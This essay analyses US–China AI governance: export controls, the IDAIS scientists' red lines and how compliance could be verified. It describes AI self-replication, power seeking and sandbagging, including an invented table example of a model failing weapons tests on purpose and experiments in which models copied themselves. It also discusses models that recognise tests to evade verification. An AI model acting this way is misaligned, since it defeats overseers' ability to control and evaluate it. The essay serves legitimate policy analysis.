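Chinese discussion of losing control of AI has changed a great deal since the Geneva talks. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian also wanted the agenda to include questions about loss of control, which are close to the subject that Chinese delegates reportedly brushed aside in 2024.

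How much the essay proves depends partly on whether Sullivan or Remler was right about Geneva. If Chinese officials found the danger abstract then, as Sullivan said, some influential people in Beijing have probably changed their minds. But Remler said they understood it all along, in which case the essay may show only that Beijing now finds it useful to say so in public. A party journal also doesn't make policy, and two months earlier the foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as fearmongering. A government can fear losing control of AI and still refuse to slow down while its rival is ahead, and the American companies that make the race argument are in much the same position.

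The change still matters for the race argument, because a shared fear makes mutual restraint more attractive. In the RAND model, a government that expects more harm from racing gains less by it. But Beijing would also have to believe that Washington might hold back, and Trump has given it little reason to. At the September summit he was again reluctant to add guardrails that might make America lose its lead. In Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), he opposed global regulation that could "control or stifle" AI but acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. China has asked for international rules since Geneva, and Xi repeated the request in Shanghai in July. Trump objected to global rules, which does not exclude a deal between the two countries, but he has not proposed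 one.

### Chips, and whether to bargain

The US has tightened its export controls since China protested about them in Geneva, and they now cover more than chips. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but kept Mythos 5 restricted to approved American users. The rule on chips in overseas data centres took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes the leaders left unresolved.

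Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks the United States can tighten the controls and cooperate on safety at the same time. He wants it to keep the largest possible lead over China while holding talks only about safety. The events of November partly support him, since Xi went ahead with the meeting and called for coordination on AI risks on the day the new rule took effect. But McGuire also wants the talks to aim for agreements that, as MacCarthy and Schonander quote him, would put "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. China would be accepting limits on its models from a country that was also cutting off its chips, and if Sullivan is right about how Beijing sees such proposals, it will be hard to persuade.

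Bessent's view that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models creates a similar difficulty. It gives Washington a reason to compare safety tests with China, but no reason to agree to any limit that would shrink the lead. Beijing can use the same reasoning to justify seeking its own lead as a defence against dangerous American models.

Sheehan proposes avoiding the bargaining through a "parallel" approach, in which each government would take safety measures for its own reasons and tell the other what it had learned, without making its actions depend on what the other did. Both might test models for their ability to help hackers, for example, because both have banks to protect. This approach requires very little trust and could survive a quarrel over chips. But it can't deliver a slowdown if each government would slow down only if the other did too, which is the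 case the race argument is about.

MacCarthy and Schonander favour Sheehan's approach and would rule out bargaining altogether. They say the United States should not even contemplate, for example, allowing China more powerful chips in return for Beijing restricting its open models, which anyone can download and modify. China may not want American chips as much as the idea assumes. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they could buy under licence, while China tried to build its own supply. MacCarthy and Schonander may also be right that raising such a trade now would wreck the talks. But such an offer would test whether China will give up something in AI in return for something else, and neither government has publicly made one.

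## The scientists' red lines: Beijing 2024 and Shanghai 2025

Neither government has publicly offered to limit its own AI, but scientists from both countries have proposed limits. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, senior Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five red lines. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for red lines that an international body could verify. Both texts are far more specific about AI than anything the two governments have signed, but neither is binding, because the signatories do not speak for their governments.

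### Who meets and who listens

The meetings are part of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started it. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang is a former president of Baidu. The first meeting was near Oxford in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. The Safe AI Forum, which began as a project of the research group FAR.AI, organises the series with local partners, including the Beijing Academy of AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), there have been five meetings so far, the latest in London in April 2026.

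Some of the Chinese signatories are close to the people who write China's rules. IDAIS's published lists include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who directs Tsinghua's institute for AI governance. Two signatories in Shanghai came from CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry that advises on policy and helps set standards. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, both Chinese companies, signed in Beijing. Nobody from a leading American AI company signed there, but Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the next two statements, in Venice and Shanghai. The first four lists contain nobody from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot.

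After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own account of the Beijing meeting, reports that the officials were enthusiastic, but this didn't commit them to anything. A better sign of the scientists' standing is CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to years of work by "policy entrepreneurs" in Chinese AI governance. In July 2025, an official of the state planning agency confirmed that the network had government support, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement. Yao and Xue both spoke at the network's first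 big public event.

The scientists' worries have also appeared in official Chinese texts. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* notes that TC260, the country's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, has identified deception and disobedience by models as risks. At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi spoke of losing control of AI, his first known mention of the risk. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* were not sure he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it, because a party journal had just used "human control" to include preserving human judgment in general. None of this proves that IDAIS changed minds in Beijing, since Chinese scientists had been raising these concerns since the late 2010s.

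### The five lines

The table gives the main wording of each red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and includes an invented example of a system crossing it.

| Red line | No AI system should... | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | A coding agent copies its own files to a rented server and starts them running |
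| Power seeking | take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence" | An agent that handles a firm's accounts gives itself permissions its task doesn't need |
| Weapons | "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" | A chatbot helps a biology graduate redesign a virus, which a search engine could not have done |
| Cyberattacks | be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | An agent breaks into a bank and empties accounts with no person directing it |
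| Deception | be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" the risk that it will cross the other lines | A model fails weapons tests on purpose, time after time |

Three of the lines cover what a system is able to do, so a model that could copy itself crosses the line even if it never does. But the line on power seeking covers what a system does, and someone would have to decide how much power is "undue".

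The replication line matters most for the race because it also covers AI building new systems of similar or greater ability, which helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. If the line forbids only unapproved improvement, a company could automate nearly all its research and still comply, provided that employees approved and assisted each step. If it forbids any system *capable* of doing the work alone, it could stop the leading companies just when they most want to continue. The text supports the stricter reading, but a government that wanted to avoid the restriction would choose the looser one.

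The scientists also described how to enforce the lines. Governments would register AI models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability. National regulators would adopt internationally aligned requirements, and international auditors would check each country's regulations. Countries that failed the audit would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The scientists also wanted companies and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

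Committing to any of these measures would require sacrifice. The burden of proof could require the most, since nobody can yet prove that a frontier model won't deceive its makers, and a regulator who took the demand literally would have to stop new frontier models. The threat to close markets is weaker between the US and China than it looks, because Washington already restricts China's access to American chips and some American models, so it has less left to withhold.

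### From Shanghai to London

The first IDAIS statement, in October 2023, treated loss of control mainly as a future danger. In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists wrote that some systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked governments to make developers evaluate advanced models, attack them deliberately to find weaknesses, and monitor them before and after release. They also wanted more research on systems that are safe by design, so that safety need not be added afterwards.

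In Shanghai, the scientists' main demand of governments was for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The audit proposed in Beijing would have examined whether a country had the right regulations, so a country with excellent rules could have passed while running a secret laboratory. The scientists had started to close that gap in Venice in September 2024, when IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed that developers show their own authorities that they would stay within the Beijing red lines, and that an international body eventually commit to methods of checking how each country enforced this. In Shanghai they made verifiability a condition of the red lines themselves.

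Deception makes that condition hard to meet. Suppose a model never tries to escape in a thousand tests. If it can recognise a test, the results show how it behaves under inspection but very little about how it will behave in use. The scientists were asking for verification while reporting evidence that some models could undermine it.

The London statement of April 2026 is longer and more practical, and does not contain the words "red line". Its English text, published in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), is mostly about criminals and terrorists using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The signatories expected groups with minimal capacity to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, and to set these down in "a legal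 compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also asked developers of the models most capable of hacking to verify users' identities and give defenders early access.

This is a retreat from the Beijing red lines on one important point. In 2024 the scientists wanted no AI system to be capable of serious autonomous cyberattacks. In 2026 they assumed very capable systems would exist and asked companies to control who could use them. The US and Chinese governments may find the new aim easier to accept, because both have reason to fear terrorists and criminals and neither has to fall behind the other to act on that fear. For the same reason, their agreement would be weaker evidence about whether China would slow down.

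### Have models crossed the lines?

Nine months after Beijing, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two models had already crossed the first line. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Xudong Pan and colleagues gave each model software that let it plan, run commands on a computer and read the results, then told it to replicate itself. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), succeeded in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion, in 90%. In a 2025 follow-up, the group found that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves. Pan later signed the Shanghai statement.

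These models copied themselves because researchers asked them to, on machines that already held their files. Escaping from a company's guarded servers is much harder. But the Beijing red line is about what a model can do, and these models copied themselves without human help, so Pan was right on a literal reading.

Shanghai AI Laboratory reached a different conclusion in July 2025. It tested 18 leading models against a framework it had written with Concordia AI, which set "yellow lines" for early warning and red lines for intolerable risk. The tests covered risks including hacking, biological and chemical threats, manipulation, deception, self-replication and unsupervised AI research. The laboratory reported that no model had crossed a red line, though some reasoning models had crossed the yellow lines for self-replication and deception. Two institutions in the same city had tested for self-replication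 within eight months of each other and disagreed about whether AI had crossed the red line, because they had set it in different places. Governments that signed the same wording could also set the line in different places in good faith.

Both sets of results are now old. The London signatories reported that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and that they outperformed PhD-level experts on tasks relevant to designing pathogens. The unprompted cyberattacks that helped change Amodei's mind came later. These cases may not meet the exact wording from Beijing, but they are close to what the scientists wanted to prevent. No auditor or market penalty followed, and Anthropic held back Mythos by its own decision.

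In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of American AI companies, used the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* to ask governments for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* judged the call unlikely to change policy, largely because of American opposition. With less than a month left before that deadline, the American and Chinese governments have announced no such agreement.

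### What Chinese developers have promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments coordinated by CAICT. They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be open about their models and advance research on frontier safety. A revised version in July 2025 added a promise to take part in international dialogue, and five more companies joined. It also committed signatories to prevent "safety and security risks in frontier fields", but didn't define those risks. Its headline commitments don't set a level of danger at which a company must stop. Concordia AI found that the published descriptions of how companies carry out the promises were too generic to show much about any one company's practice.

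Zhipu AI would have to give up more to keep its 2024 Seoul promise to hold back models that were too risky. But according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by 2025. Compliance elsewhere was patchy too. DeepSeek was absent from the second round of the Chinese commitments.

The best example of Chinese restraint is a step a company took without having promised to. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model that was far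 better at hacking than its last one.

The removal was a real, if small, sacrifice, and it counts against the crudest form of the race argument, that no Chinese developer would ever give up any capability for safety. It is not evidence of reciprocity, because Moonshot didn't make the removal depend on anything an American company did. Moonshot also made no promise about its next model, and it published the weights in November, so anyone with the skill and computing power can try to train the missing knowledge back in. The London signatories recommended the same technique for dangerous biological knowledge, to slow its spread until stronger safeguards exist, but they did not consider it a lasting solution by itself.

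Outsiders can check only part of Moonshot's account. Anyone who downloads the model can repeat the hacking test and see whether it scores 81%, but they would need the company's training data to confirm what it removed.

### How inspectors could check

A government that agreed to red lines would want to know whether the other side had undeclared AI systems, what it had trained, and how the trained systems behaved. No single method covers all three.

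| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and tracking chips | A stock large enough to train a frontier model | What the chips are doing, and smuggled or secretly made chips |
| Inspecting data centres | Undeclared sites, or more chips than a country declared | Work spread across many small sites |
| Checking training | A run that differs from what the developer declared | Training on chips outside the scheme |
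| Testing finished models | Dangerous abilities and behaviour | A model that hides its abilities, or one the developer never hands over |

Chips are the natural place to start because very few companies can make the best ones, and the size and power demand of large data centres make them hard to hide. But even a full count of chips would not show whether a company was using them to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions.

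In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how a model was trained. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights during training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the run, including the data. The inspectors would start from one snapshot, repeat a short stretch of the training and see whether they arrived at the next one. If they did not, the developer had used different data or a different method from those in the record. The scheme needs chips that their owner can't tamper with and a place where inspectors can repeat the training without taking a copy of the model.

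In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) identify six largely independent ways to verify compliance. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to get past all six. But they warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies, and their plan covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips.

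That limit matters for the Beijing lines because the two models in the first Fudan experiment can run on a handful of chips. Monitoring might catch a company training such a model, but not someone who later downloads and modifies it. Chip monitoring also suits a cap on the size of training runs much better than a ban on deception, because inspectors can measure computing power without understanding the model but can't detect deception that way.

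Chinese researchers are also interested in the problem. Dong Ting of Tsinghua wants scientists in both countries to work out checks that would not expose weights or trade secrets, but concedes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that political questions would remain, such as where to draw the lines. Negotiators would also have to settle how restrictions end, since a government might accept a pause more readily if it knew what would end it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends asking American and Chinese experts which risks they fear and which remedies look most promising, as a step towards agreeing when development could safely continue.

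### Scientists cannot sign for states

The signatures of Fu Ying and Bengio place no duty on Beijing or Washington. China's government can also gain a reputation for caution by hosting such meetings while giving up very little. These points are a strong objection to treating the red lines as evidence that China would hold back.

The usual reply is that unofficial dialogue makes it easier for governments to act later. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a group of American and Chinese security experts, whose work helps inform official discussions, urged both governments to prepare for an AI system interfering with nuclear command networks. In February, NTI (2026), an American non-profit, and a Chinese arms control association issued a joint statement from unofficial biosecurity talks. They called for cooperation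 to stop non-state actors misusing biology and for joint work on risks where AI meets the life sciences.

The Pugwash conferences, unofficial meetings of scientists that grew out of the 1955 Russell–Einstein manifesto against nuclear war, are a documented case of how far scientists can move governments. In 1962 Washington and Moscow could not agree on a nuclear test ban, mainly because underground explosions are hard to tell from earthquakes and the Soviet Union did not want foreign inspectors. At a Pugwash meeting that September, American and Soviet scientists proposed placing sealed automatic earthquake detectors, or "black boxes", on each side's territory. In December Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy accepting three such stations on Soviet soil and two or three inspections a year. The United States would not accept fewer than seven inspections, and the complete ban failed.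 In 1963 the two countries and Britain instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's borders. They continued testing underground.

The scientists had produced a verification method that a hostile government was willing to discuss, but they could not settle how much inspection was enough. If AI follows the same course, registration of large training runs is the Beijing proposal most likely to reach a treaty, because inspectors could check it largely by monitoring chips and data centres. The ban on deception would have to wait until there are tests that a deceptive model can't fool.
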